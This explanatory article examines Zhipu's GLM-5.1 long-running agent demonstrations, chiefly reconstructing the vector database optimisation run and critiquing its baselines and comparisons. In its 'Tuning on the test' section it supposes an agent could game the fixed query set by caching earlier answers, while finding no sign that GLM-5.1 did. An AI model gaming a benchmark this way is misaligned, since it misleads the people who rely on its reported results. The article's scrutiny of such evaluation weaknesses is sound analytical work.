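# GLM-5.1's long-running demonstrations: a vector database, GPU kernels and a desktop in the browser

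## What Zhipu released and what the three runs were meant to show

GLM-5.1 is a large language model for programming and other multi-step work. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which operates abroad as Z.ai, released it on 7 April 2026, two months after its predecessor, GLM-5. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong early that year, according to VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*. Since January 2025, the company has been on the US Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*.

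Zhipu released GLM-5.1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download them, change them and use them commercially. It also published accounts of three long unattended runs. In one, GLM-5.1 sped up a vector database, a program that finds the stored items most similar to a query. In another, it rewrote machine-learning code to run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). In the third, which lasted eight hours, it built an imitation of a Linux desktop that works inside a web browser.

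The model is a "mixture of experts": most of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, lists 256 such experts per layer, eight of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. GLM-5.1 has about 750 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion per token, so it needs much less computation to run than its size suggests.

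Sources disagree on the exact number of parameters. Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives 744 billion, while VentureBeat and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.1*, give 754 billion. The higher figure matches the published files, which SemiAnalysis reports contain 753,864,139,008 parameters for each of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Zhipu's count most likely leaves out an extra layer in those files that drafts upcoming tokens to speed up the model's output. The gap of just under 10 billion is about the size of one layer of experts (257 experts × 3 matrices × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 9.7 billion).

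### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, a program that gives it tools, feeds back the results and controls when it runs again. An agent is a model working through tools in this loop. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax. The model requests a run of the shop's tests, and the harness runs them and adds the output to the model's input. One test fails, so the model requests the file with the tax rules, changes a line and requests the tests again. Each request is a tool call, and each step the model takes within the session is a turn. Once the tests pass, the model writes a closing message and the session ends, unless the harness prompts the model to continue.

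Everything the model takes into account at a given turn, including the task, its earlier steps and the output of its tools, has to fit in its context window. GLM-5.1's window holds 202,752 tokens, roughly 150,000 English words. That is a lot for the tax bug but very little for the runs described here. The database run took more than 6,000 tool calls. If all of them had stayed in one window, each would have had an average of about 34 tokens to cover the request, the result and the model's reasoning. The harness must therefore have dropped or condensed older material, or started new sessions.

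Zhipu also counts the vector database run in iterations. Each iteration is one version of the database that the model submitted for measurement. The run had 655 iterations and more than 6,000 tool calls, or about nine calls per iteration. The company's headline numbers use iterations, turns and tool calls, which are different units. Tasks that take an agent hundreds or thousands of steps are called long-horizon tasks.

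### The plateau claim

According to Zhipu's repository, earlier models, including GLM-5, "apply familiar techniques for quick initial gains, then plateau", and more time does not help them. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.1 instead revisits its reasoning, changes strategy and keeps improving over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls, so "the longer it runs, the better the result."

In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, an announcement on its official account, Zhipu concedes that keeping a model running for eight hours is not difficult, and says the hard part is making the eighth hour's work useful. That distinction is right, because a simple harness can keep almost any model running overnight. Testing for progress means giving an older and a newer model the same harness and budget and seeing whose results still improve late in the run. Zhipu reports such a comparison between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 for the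 GPU task, where GLM-5 levelled off sooner, but not for the database or the desktop.

The eight-hour figure attached to the release is imprecise. Zhipu's announcement describes GLM-5.1 working on a single task for "over 8 hours", while VentureBeat writes "up to eight hours". Zhipu also calls GLM-5.1 the only open model that can sustain eight hours of work by the criteria of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. But METR's best-known measure is based on how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, rather than how long the model runs. These times can differ widely, since a model might finish an eight-hour human task in twenty minutes or spend eight hours on something that a person would do in one. The announcement gives no METR result for GLM-5.1.

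The other number comes from a post on X by Lou, whom VentureBeat describes as a leader at Z.ai. Lou wrote that agents could do about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could now do 1,700. The post, as VentureBeat quotes it, does not define a step or name a task, and 1,700 matches none of the three runs. The database took over 6,000 tool calls, the GPU task had a cap of 1,200 turns per problem, and the desktop took a little over 1,200 steps. The starting point of 20 is also doubtful, because *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report on the previous model, said in February that coding agents could write code autonomously for hours. Runs did get longer in this period, but no one can check the claim of an 85-fold increase in a few months.

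### Why these three tasks

*GLM-5.1* (2026), a blog summary of Zhipu's launch post "GLM-5.1: Towards Long-Horizon Tasks", says the post arranges the demonstrations by how much structured feedback the model receives. The database task has a single score, the number of searches the database answers per second, and the database must still find at least 95% of the true nearest matches. The GPU task has 50 separate problems, each scored by how many times faster the new code runs than a reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The desktop task has no score. Instead, after each round the harness had the model review what it had built and decide what was missing.

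The desktop run differs most from the other two because it has no numerical score. A speedup on a GPU problem is as clear a signal as a count of searches per second, and Zhipu's announcement groups these two tasks as the ones with clear numerical metrics. When a program returns a score, an agent can discard every change that lowers it, so even mediocre ideas lead to progress if there are enough of them and the agent keeps the best version. Without a score, nothing outside the model corrects it when it wrongly takes the work to be finished. Zhipu says other models fail at the desktop task in this way, stopping after they produce a taskbar and a placeholder window or two.

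The desktop is therefore the most ambitious of the three tests, but also the weakest evidence for the plateau claim, because it has no score that could level off or keep rising. Zhipu acknowledges part of this in the announcement, calling the desktop the case with the weakest feedback signal and listing reliable self-assessment among the problems still to solve, along with leaving dead ends earlier and staying consistent over thousands of tool calls.

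### How Zhipu trained GLM-5, and what it has disclosed about GLM-5.1

The GLM-5 report describes a model that Zhipu already intended for long agent tasks. After general pre-training, Zhipu lengthened the context window during a "mid-training" phase, first to 32,000 tokens, then to 128,000 and finally to 200,000. The later stages used a growing share of long documents and synthetic records of agents at work. Zhipu also joined source files, code changes and bug reports from the same software project into single training sequences, using about 10 million pairs of a reported issue and the change proposed for it. These sequences are meant to show the model a reported problem together with the relevant files and the fix.

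Zhipu then fine-tuned GLM-5 on worked examples. It built many environments in which code runs and collected agent sessions from them. When a session contained a mistake, the company left it in but excluded it from the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The model thus learned from the steps that corrected mistakes without learning to make them. GLM-5 also gained what Zhipu calls preserved thinking, which means that in coding sessions it keeps its reasoning from earlier turns instead of redoing it each turn.

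Then followed reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Zhipu's algorithm builds on a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the reasoning stage, each group had 32 attempts. If 8 succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones.

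In long agent tasks, one attempt may take far longer than another, and the processors sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. For its agent stage, Zhipu therefore let the machines that generate attempts and the machines that update the model run independently. But by the time a long attempt ends, the model has changed, so the attempt comes from an outdated version. To correct for this, Zhipu calculates the ratio between each token's probability under the current model and under the version that generated it, and limits how far that ratio can depart from 1. The practice tasks included more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments, along with work in a command-line terminal and searches that combine several facts. After a further stage of general reinforcement learning, a last round of training used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that had weakened.

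All of this describes GLM-5, the model that Zhipu says plateaus. Whatever makes GLM-5.1 different must come from work the company did afterwards, and it has disclosed almost nothing about that work. A copy of the GLM-5.1 model card on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gives the GLM-5 report as the citation for both models. In its announcement, Zhipu says that breaking through the plateau was the "training goal" of GLM-5.1, but not how it pursued that goal. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

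SemiAnalysis found the two models' configuration files identical except for a software version number, so the architecture did not change. In Zhipu's own benchmark table, scores rose from 48.3 to 68.7 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, and from 35.9 to 42.7 on NL2Repo, a test of writing a whole code repository from a written description. Results in competition mathematics and graduate-level science barely changed or fell slightly. This pattern is consistent with additional training on agent and coding tasks on top of the same base model, but it does not show what those tasks were or whether they resembled the demonstrations. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Zhipu did explain some of its changes for the later GLM-5.2, including a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

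### What Zhipu published and what it kept

Zhipu ran all three demonstrations itself. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* noted that no independent evaluations existed when the model came out. How much an outsider can check depends on what the company released.

| Material | Public? |
|---|---|
| Weights of GLM-5.1 | Yes, on Hugging Face and ModelScope |
| Technical report | For GLM-5 only |
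| Training data and methods of GLM-5.1 | No |
| Accounts of the three runs | Yes, with performance charts and a video of the desktop's code changes |
| Harnesses | Apparently not, only brief descriptions |
| Full prompts | Apparently not |
| Logs of the sessions | Apparently not |
| Finished code of the database, GPU programs and desktop | Apparently not |

Lou's post presented GLM-5.1 as something "the open-source community can verify with their own hands". The open weights make that possible in principle for anyone with the hardware to run them, though Willison gives their size as 1.51 terabytes. The database and GPU tasks also come from public benchmarks, VectorDBBench and KernelBench, so an outsider could write a new harness, run the model and compare the scores with Zhipu's. A lower score would be hard to interpret, because the new harness might be the cause rather than the model.

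The desktop run is much harder to repeat. In *GLM-5.1*, the launch-day discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader asked Zhipu to share the harness for it, and nobody supplied one. Another reader quoted the task from the launch post, which was to build "a Linux-style desktop environment as a web application". Outsiders have only that phrase and Zhipu's own pictures and descriptions, without the full prompt, the instructions for each round of review or the finished code.

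## The vector database run, step by step

The changes that GLM-5.1 made to the database are familiar techniques whose effects one can estimate, so outsiders can reconstruct much of the run.

A vector database stores items as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software converts each photo, sentence or product into a vector in such a way that similar items get similar numbers. To find photos like a new one, the database takes the new photo's vector, q, and looks for the stored vectors x at the smallest distance from it. For vectors of 128 numbers, the squared distance is

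d² = (q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (q₁₂₈ − x₁₂₈)².

The run used SIFT-1M, a standard dataset of one million vectors with 128 numbers each. Every vector describes the pattern of light and dark around one point in a photograph. The dataset also includes 10,000 test queries with their true nearest neighbours, so a test program can check a database's answers.

An exact search calculates the distance from the query to all million vectors. It never misses a neighbour, but each query costs 128 million subtractions and as many multiplications. An approximate search looks only at vectors that are likely to be close, which is far quicker but sometimes misses a true neighbour. Recall measures how often that happens. If the database returns k results for a query, then

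recall = (true k nearest neighbours among the results) / k,

averaged over all queries. With k = 10, the 10,000 test queries have 100,000 true neighbours between them, and a database with 95% recall finds 95,000. No account of the run gives the value of k that the test used.

The score is queries per second (QPS), so recall above the required 95% doesn't raise it. An exact search would pass with 100% recall, but giving up the extra five percentage points for speed should produce a higher score.

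### A coding challenge and its namesake

In VectorDBBench, the coding challenge used for the run, the model receives a skeleton program in Rust, a language often used for fast systems software. The skeleton defines the web addresses where the database accepts requests, but the functions behind them are empty. The model has to write the storage and search code, using tools to edit files, compile, test and profile (measure where a program spends its time). This description comes from *How GLM-5.1 Ran 6,000+ Tool Calls* (2026), an account of Zhipu's results by the software consultancy Lushbinary. The blog summary of Zhipu's launch post calls the challenge open source. Neither source says who wrote the challenge.

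Anyone who searches for VectorDBBench will probably find a different tool with the same name, published by Zilliz, the company behind the Milvus vector database. The download statistics page *vectordb-bench* on pepy.tech counts about 80,000 downloads of it. Zilliz's *VectorDBBench* presents the tool as a way to compare the speed and cost of existing databases and cloud services, whereas the coding challenge tests a model's ability to write a database.

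Scores from the two are not comparable. For example, Apache Doris' *Performance Testing and Analysis* reports 989.1 QPS at more than 97% recall on a dataset from Zilliz's tool. Doris is a complete analytics database, and its test vectors have 768 numbers, six times as many as those in SIFT-1M. Because of these differences, GLM-5.1's 21,500 QPS does not mean its program is twenty times better than Doris.

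Zilliz's *Announcing VDBBench 1.0* criticises the kind of test the coding challenge uses. It calls SIFT a legacy dataset because the vectors in current applications have 768 to 3,072 numbers. It also objects to measuring peak QPS, because a high peak can hide slow answers to individual users. Both criticisms are fair when choosing a database. They matter less for a test of programming, which needs a clear score more than a realistic one, but they mean that 21,500 QPS doesn't predict how the program would perform in real use.

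### How Zhipu extended the test

The challenge normally allows 50 turns of tool use, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the record under that limit, at 3,547 QPS. According to Lushbinary, Zhipu wanted to know whether the limit was holding models back or whether they would run out of ideas anyway. Zhipu removed the limit and put an outer loop around the task. In each iteration, GLM-5.1 could make any number of tool calls, and it decided when to submit a version and what to try next.

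This gave GLM-5.1 two kinds of feedback. Its own tests and profiles showed where the program was slow, and the official measurement showed whether a change had helped. Because it could test before each submission, the 655 iterations do not include everything it tried. Some of the more than 6,000 tool calls probably went into ideas it dropped before submitting them.

The accounts differ on the harness. Lushbinary writes that Zhipu used the framework of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, while the blog summary describes a framework "inspired by" it. Zhipu could easily have used Claude Code itself, since the company's documentation lists it among the programs GLM-5.1 was optimised for. Anyone trying to repeat the run could use Claude Code, which is publicly available, but not a private imitation of it. The accounts also omit the processor, the number of cores and the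 duration of the run.

### The version it started from

Zhipu's documentation puts the final throughput at 6.9 times that of the "initial production version", but does not describe that version. Dividing the final 21,500 QPS by 6.9 gives a starting point of about 3,100 QPS. *GLM‑5.1 Outperforms Claude Opus in Benchmarks*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, captions the chart of the run as going from 3,500 to 21,500 QPS, which would be a factor of 6.1. The 3,500 may be Claude's record, rounded.

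According to VentureBeat, the database scanned the full collection until about iteration 90, reading 512 bytes per vector. That is the size of 128 numbers at 32 bits, or four bytes, each. At 16 bits a vector takes 256 bytes, and at 8 bits it takes 128. A full scan at 32 bits therefore reads

1,000,000 × 512 bytes = 512 MB per query,

and at 3,100 queries per second that comes to about 1.6 terabytes per second. This is a great deal. A server with two processors and twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory on each has a theoretical peak of about 0.92 terabytes per second. A single core that reads 15 gigabytes per second would manage about 30 such queries.

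So if the starting version did scan everything, it cannot have been a naive program. It most likely loaded each block of vectors once and compared it with several waiting queries. If eight queries share each read, the traffic falls to 0.2 terabytes per second, which a good server can handle. A processor with a very large cache, the fast memory on the chip, could also have kept much of the data there. Or the "initial production version" may have come later than its name suggests and already avoided a full scan. Without the code and the hardware details, no one outside Zhipu can tell, so it is unclear what kind of program the factor of 6.9 is measured against.

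### The six redesigns

Lushbinary lists six redesigns with the throughput after each. VentureBeat gives the same figures for the clustered search, the two-stage scoring and the finished program. Only Lushbinary gives the figures of 10,400, 15,500 and 18,400 QPS.

| Change | Iteration | QPS afterwards | Gain over the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered search, 16-bit vectors | about 90 | 6,400 | 2.1× (from about 3,100) |
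| One thread per query | between 90 and 240 | 10,400 | 1.6× |
| 8-bit scoring, then 16-bit reranking | about 240 | 13,400 | 1.3× |
| Shorter candidate lists | after 240 | 15,500 | 1.2× |
| Two-level routing | after 240 | 18,400 | 1.2× |
| 8-bit routing and early pruning | after 240 | 21,500 | 1.2× |

**Clustered search.** The model replaced the full scan with an inverted file index, or IVF. Before any queries arrive, the program groups similar vectors into clusters and records the centre of each. When a query arrives, the program compares it with the centres and searches only the few nearest clusters. Engineers call this probing.

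Suppose there are 1,000 clusters of 1,000 vectors each, and the program probes ten. It calculates 1,000 distances to the centres and 10 × 1,000 distances to vectors, or 11,000 in total instead of a million. With 16-bit numbers, it reads about 2.8 MB per query instead of 512 MB. The price is that a true neighbour may lie just across the border of a cluster that the program does not probe. Probing more clusters raises recall and lowers speed, so the number of probes is the main setting to tune. (The cluster counts here are only an illustration, as the real ones are not public.)

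Switching to 16 bits again halves the amount of data read. It loses no accuracy on this dataset because the standard SIFT-1M files contain only whole numbers between 0 and 255, which a 16-bit number can represent exactly.

Throughput only roughly doubled, a surprisingly small gain given that the example cuts the reading by a factor of about 180. Something else must have become the bottleneck once the scan took less time.

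**One thread per query.** That cost was probably the coordination of threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel. The database had been running many queries at once and also splitting each one among several threads. Splitting helps when a query is a long scan. After the move to clusters, each query needed so little work that handing out the pieces, waiting for the slowest and merging the results could take as long as the search. If 16 queries each split into 16 pieces on a 16-core machine, 256 pieces compete for 16 cores. GLM-5.1 changed the program so that a single thread handled each query, while many queries still ran in parallel. Each core could then keep its query and candidates in its cache. Splitting can make a single query finish sooner, but the benchmark measures only how many queries finish per second.

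**Two-stage scoring.** Around iteration 240, the program began to score the vectors in the probed clusters with 8-bit numbers, keep a shortlist of the best and recalculate only those distances at 16 bits. The 8-bit scores may be slightly wrong, but that doesn't matter if the true neighbours make the shortlist, because the 16-bit pass then puts them in order. In the example above, the 10,000 vectors take 1.28 MB at 8 bits instead of 2.56 MB, and rechecking a shortlist of 200 adds only 0.05 MB. The processor can also handle twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in one instruction.

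Throughput rose by 29%. Halving the data did not double the speed because scoring had taken only part of each query's time, roughly 45% if the change halved scoring time and affected nothing else.

The values in SIFT-1M are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each fits exactly in one byte. A program that stored them unchanged would get exact distances at 8 bits and would not need a second pass to rerank the results. Either GLM-5.1 rescaled the values in a way that lost precision, or the reranking was unnecessary. It is unclear from the published descriptions which happened.

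**Shorter candidate lists.** Every vector on the shortlist requires another slow read from a scattered place in memory. GLM-5.1 reduced the number of candidates that the 8-bit stage passed on. A shorter list is more likely to drop a true neighbour, so this change gave up some of whatever recall the database had above 95%. It changed a setting within the two-stage design, although Lushbinary counts it as a structural transition.

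**Two-level routing.** By this point, finding the right clusters had become a large part of the work. With N vectors in K clusters and p probes, a query needs about

K + p × N / K

distance calculations. Smaller and more numerous clusters reduce the second term but increase the first, because the program must compare the query with every centre. GLM-5.1 grouped the clusters into "super-clusters" so that it could skip most centres. Imagine 4,000 clusters in 100 groups of 40. The program compares the query with the 100 group centres, opens the best 33 groups and checks the 33 × 40 centres inside them. That makes 1,420 comparisons instead of 4,000. The 33 is Lushbinary's figure for how many regions the program expanded, while the other numbers are invented. Few programmers would choose 33 in advance, so it probably came out of repeated trials against the recall limit.

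**8-bit routing and early pruning.** In the last redesign, the program also compared queries with cluster centres at 8 bits, using processor instructions called VNNI. These multiply many pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products in one step. They suit the task because the squared distance can be rewritten as

|q − x|² = |q|² − 2 q·x + |x|².

The term |q|² is the same for every x, and the program can calculate |x|² in advance. Only q·x remains, which is a sum of products.

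The program also began to skip clusters that seemed unlikely to contain close matches. Lushbinary does not give the rule, but this can be done safely. If a cluster's centre is at distance D from the query and all its vectors lie within r of the centre, none of them can be closer to the query than D − r. Once the program has k results that are all closer than that, it can skip the cluster without missing a better result. A looser rule skips more clusters but loses some recall.

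### The staircase and the failed versions

Zhipu describes the run's progress as a staircase. For many iterations GLM-5.1 adjusted settings within one design and gained little, and then a redesign raised throughput to a new level. The shape alone is weak evidence of anything. A chart of the best score so far can only stay flat or go up, so even random trial and error produces steps.

The order of the redesigns is better evidence. Clustering made the scan fast and left thread coordination as a major overhead, which GLM-5.1 then removed. It next reduced the work needed for scoring, then for reranking, and then for finding the clusters. Lushbinary reports that the model analysed its benchmark logs to find the current bottleneck before each redesign, and the order fits that account. Applying a list of tricks at random would be unlikely to produce such a sensible order.

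Each step adds between 2,000 and 4,000 QPS, so the steps look about equally high on a chart of QPS, but they save very different amounts of time per query. At 3,100 QPS the machine spends about 320 microseconds per query, at 13,400 it spends 75, and at 21,500 it spends 47. About 90% of the total saving had therefore come by iteration 240. The remaining 415 iterations still raised throughput by a factor of 1.6, which supports Zhipu's claim that the model kept making progress, though the returns per iteration diminished.

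According to Lushbinary, red crosses on the chart mark versions whose recall fell below 95%, and they are concentrated around the redesigns. VentureBeat adds that GLM-5.1 diagnosed these failures and adjusted its parameters to restore the accuracy. Settings that suit one design rarely suit the next, so a program that has just moved to clusters may search too few of them, and a new 8-bit stage may pass on too few candidates. The model then has to raise those numbers until recall recovers, and can later lower them until recall is closer to the 95% limit.

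Lushbinary sees "genuine engineering judgment" in this pattern. The recovery shows that GLM-5.1 could keep a promising design while repairing it, instead of going back to the last version that passed. But the model need not have decided to break the rule in most of the failures, because nearly any new approximation loses recall until someone tunes it. The change to one thread per query is an exception, since it affects which core does the work, not which vectors the program examines, and so should not change recall. If crosses cluster there as well, they suggest bugs or other changes the model made at the same time.

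Tuning so close to the limit could overfit the settings to the test queries, but the effect should be small for new queries from the same source. If the benchmark uses all 10,000 queries, chance moves the average recall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The number of clusters to open, the length of the shortlist and the pruning rule all suit SIFT-1M, but vectors with 768 or more numbers would need new settings and perhaps a different design.

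### What was already standard

All six changes used known techniques. IVF with compressed vectors has been standard since about 2011, and servers commonly give each request its own thread. *GaussDB-Vector* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a large production database that uses vector compression, multithreading and instructions that process many numbers at once.

Combining a rough first pass with a precise second one is just as familiar. Zilliz's *1bit压缩+高召回,RaBitQ如何成为AI infra的embedding 量化最优解*, a Chinese article about the Milvus database, describes an index that groups vectors into clusters, filters candidates with codes that use one bit per number, and then compares the remaining candidates more precisely. On SIFT-1M, Zilliz reports four times the throughput with recall above 95%. These codes are much more compressed than GLM-5.1's, which use 8 bits per number. Zvec (2026), an article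 on the embedded vector database of that name, also tests 1-bit codes followed by reranking on the original vectors.

All these ideas were very likely in GLM-5.1's training data, so "changing strategy" here probably means switching between known techniques rather than inventing new ones. The achievement was to choose among them, make them work together in a program that GLM-5.1 wrote from empty functions, and find settings that kept recall above the limit. That isn't trivial, and most performance engineering by people is the same kind of work.

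HNSW, a well-known alternative, is missing from every account of the run. Many of the fastest databases for a million vectors use this graph index, which links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. bledden's *341x Faster* describes a Rust database of this kind that went from 52 to 17,746 QPS on SIFT-1M after eleven optimisations and two bug fixes. That figure is not directly comparable with GLM-5.1's 21,500, because bledden's program was built for ANN-Benchmarks, a public ranking that tests each program on a single processor core, while GLM-5.1's database received queries through a web interface and ran many in parallel. If Zhipu's machine had dozens of cores, bledden's program handles far more queries per second on each core.

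In the reported history, GLM-5.1 changed its basic search method once, around iteration 90, and spent the remaining 565 iterations making clustered search faster. It may also have tried graph-based search and dropped it before submitting a version.

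## What the sixfold database figure compares

Zhipu gives two ratios for the database run, and they start from different baselines. In the launch post, as the blog summary relays it, the company compares the final 21,500 QPS with the 3,547 QPS that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in a 50-turn session:

21,500 / 3,547 ≈ 6.1.

The factor of 6.9 in Zhipu's documentation instead measures how far GLM-5.1 improved on its own first production version, which ran at about 3,100 QPS. The factor of 6.1 is a poor measure, despite appearances, of how two models compare.

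Claude's record was about 14% faster than GLM-5.1's first production version, so GLM-5.1's whole lead came from the work it did afterwards.

### The missing half of the comparison

The comparison with Claude changes both the model and the budget. GLM-5.1 made more than 6,000 tool calls, about 120 times as many as Claude could make at one call per turn. Zhipu has published results for two of the four possible combinations of model and budget.

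| | 50 turns | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Not published | 21,500 QPS |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,547 QPS | Not published |

GLM-5.1's score after 50 turns would show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the larger budget. If it was 3,000 QPS, the budget would account for a factor of 7.2 and the switch from Claude to GLM-5.1 for a factor of 0.85, a slight loss. If it was 7,000 QPS, the budget would account for a factor of 3.1 and the model for a factor of 2.0.

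The run's history points towards the lower figure. At about nine tool calls per iteration, GLM-5.1 would have reached its fifth or sixth iteration after 50 calls, and it did not switch from full scans to clustered search until about the 90th iteration. But a model told that it has only 50 turns may plan differently and try clustered search straight away.

Testing Claude without a limit would show whether GLM-5.1 has any advantage on long runs. If Claude also reached about 21,500 QPS, the sixfold difference would come from the extra time, which either model could use. If Claude levelled off at 5,000 QPS, Zhipu would have strong evidence that GLM-5.1 stays productive for longer.

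The harness differed as well. During its long run, GLM-5.1 got an official measurement of every version it submitted. It is unclear whether Claude got such feedback during its 50 turns, or whether the two models' programs ran on the same machine.

Zhipu reports no other model's result from the extended loop on this task. A run with GLM-5 would be especially useful, because Zhipu names it as a model that plateaus. On the GPU task, Zhipu allowed GLM-5 and two Claude models to run as long as GLM-5.1. The Decoder notes that Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead of GLM-5.1 and was still improving at the end. This is a good reason to expect Claude to exceed 3,547 QPS on the database task if it had more turns. That figure is the best result within a limit of 50 turns, although VentureBeat calls it a "performance ceiling".

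### Out of ideas or out of turns?

Zhipu's case is stronger on the question behind the experiment, which was whether models on this task run out of ideas or only out of turns. A single model that keeps improving is enough to show that useful ideas remain after 50 turns, without any comparison to a rival. According to the blog summary, GLM-5.1 had not levelled off after 100 submissions, and its throughput more than tripled after the switch to clusters at about iteration 90. At the same pace, a session of 50 tool calls would have ended before any of the six redesigns. The summary also states that the earlier record came from a single 50-turn session, so anyone who reads the whole sentence can see the difference in budget.

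This answers the question for one model but doesn't show whether GLM-5.1 is unusual, which is what the plateau claim is about. If the 50-turn limit also held back Claude and GLM-5, the run is mainly evidence that 50 turns are too few for this benchmark. Lushbinary similarly concludes that short sessions work poorly for many optimisation tasks.

Some evidence suggests that Claude can make gains of this size too. In the launch-day Hacker News discussion, the developer Max Woolf (minimaxir) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had made already fast Rust code up to six times faster, and that the code still passed all its tests. Woolf had the agent write benchmarks, record a baseline and then make the code at least 1.4 times faster without cheating or reducing output quality. Five rounds that each made the code 1.4 times faster would make it about 5.4 times faster overall (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4).

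The comment is an informal report of a best case, without the programs' names or the number of rounds they took. A sixfold gain may be far easier on one program than on another, so the comment can't fill the empty cell in the table. But it makes it hard to claim that only GLM-5.1 could achieve a sixfold gain in Rust.

### Tuning on the test

GLM-5.1 submitted hundreds of versions to a test on one dataset, and a version counted only if its recall reached 95%. If many versions have a true recall just below 95%, a few will pass because the test queries happen to suit them. These will tend to be fast, since a program can search faster when it accepts lower recall. Choosing the fastest version that passes therefore favours those that passed by luck. This is called selection on the test set, and it can make a program look better than it would on new queries.

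Chance moves the measured recall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Even if it had raised a version's measured recall by three times that amount, to 95%, the true recall would be 94.7%. For comparison, bledden's Rust database answered 5,735 queries per second at 97.7% recall and would answer about 7,700 at 95%, which is roughly 11% more speed for each point of recall given up. At that rate, a recall 0.3 points lower would make it about 3% faster. GLM-5.1's program works differently, but luck with the queries is unlikely to explain much of a sixfold gain.

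Noise in the speed measurements could matter more. On shared cloud machines, bledden saw speeds vary by about 12% and reversed some changes that had only seemed to slow the program down. If Zhipu's machine was as noisy, the best of several hundred readings could overstate the final speed by a tenth or more. Measuring the finished program again a few times would remove this error.

A fixed set of queries also makes cheating possible. At 21,500 QPS, 10,000 queries last less than half a second, so a longer test has to repeat them. A database that stored its earlier answers would then hardly need to search. There is no sign that GLM-5.1 did this, and the six redesigns all reduce the work needed for real searches. Still, a test on queries that the model had never been able to try would show conclusively whether it had relied on stored answers.

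Such a check would be easy to make. Zhipu could have let GLM-5.1 tune on 5,000 of the queries and scored the finished program once on the other 5,000. SIFT-1M also comes with separate training vectors, as SQLite, the maker of a widely used small database, notes on a page of its own search tests. Some of these could serve as extra queries if the program had not used them. Finding the true neighbours of 10,000 new queries by exact search takes

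10,000 × 1,000,000 × 128 = 1.28 trillion multiplications,

which a good server can finish within minutes. Zhipu reports no held-out test of this kind.

Testing with new queries would still not show whether the design works on other data. Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) argue in *VIBE*, a benchmark for vector search, that the datasets in existing benchmarks no longer represent current applications. Zilliz similarly objects that SIFT vectors are short by current standards.

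SIFT-1M suits a program like GLM-5.1's in two ways. At 8 bits per number, its million vectors take 128 MB, much of which may fit in the cache of a large server processor, while a million vectors of 768 numbers would take 768 MB. Modern vectors also usually contain fractions instead of SIFT's small whole numbers, so storing them at 8 bits loses accuracy, and the program may have to recheck more candidates to keep 95% recall. Testing the program on longer vectors that contain fractions would show how much of its speed depends on SIFT-1M.

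### How fast is 21,500 QPS?

SIFT-1M results have been published for established search libraries, but on very different machines. The table includes hnswlib (the reference program for the HNSW graph index), Google's ScaNN and Meta's FAISS. The three rows after GLM-5.1's come from bledden, who estimated the speeds at 95% recall from neighbouring results. The last two come from *MojoVec*, a forum post by the developer of a search engine of that name, comparing it with FAISS.

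| Program | QPS | Recall | Machine and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1's database | 21,500 | At least 95% | Unknown machine, parallel queries over HTTP |
| bledden's database | about 7,700 | about 95% | Intel Xeon server (AWS r6i.16xlarge), one thread |
| hnswlib | about 5,500 | about 95% | Same type of server, one thread |
| ScaNN | about 5,400 | about 95% | Same type of server, one thread |
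| FAISS (HNSW) | 17,330 | 99.2% | Apple Silicon, search only |
| MojoVec (HNSW) | 23,783 | 99.2% | Apple Silicon, search only |

The 17,746 QPS that bledden gives as a headline figure is missing here because the program had only 78.6% recall at that speed.

GLM-5.1's database is about 3.9 times as fast as hnswlib in this table, but hnswlib used a single thread. If its speed grew in proportion to the number of cores, four cores would be enough to match GLM-5.1's result.

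Zhipu's machine probably had at least that many. If the first production version compared each query with all million vectors, 3,100 QPS required about 400 billion multiplications per second. A modern server core can theoretically do roughly 100 billion per second at most, so the job would have needed more than four cores in practice. On 16 cores, 21,500 QPS would be about 1,340 per core, a quarter of hnswlib's single-thread speed.

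That calculation is somewhat unfair to GLM-5.1. Its database had to receive each query as a web request and send back a reply, while the libraries ran inside the test program. This overhead can be significant when the search is short, and hnswlib needs only about 180 microseconds per query. Zvec notes the same problem with its own tests against the search engine Elasticsearch, which answers over HTTP, and treats the result as a comparison of whole systems. Cores also share memory, so programs rarely speed up in full proportion to the number of cores.

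QPS depends on the size of the machine, so a figure means little without the hardware details. In a Hacker News discussion of Zvec, a commenter called ashvardanian wrote that 100,000 QPS was easy to reach in 2023 on a large two-processor server, with at least 100 million vectors. The commenter didn't give the recall.

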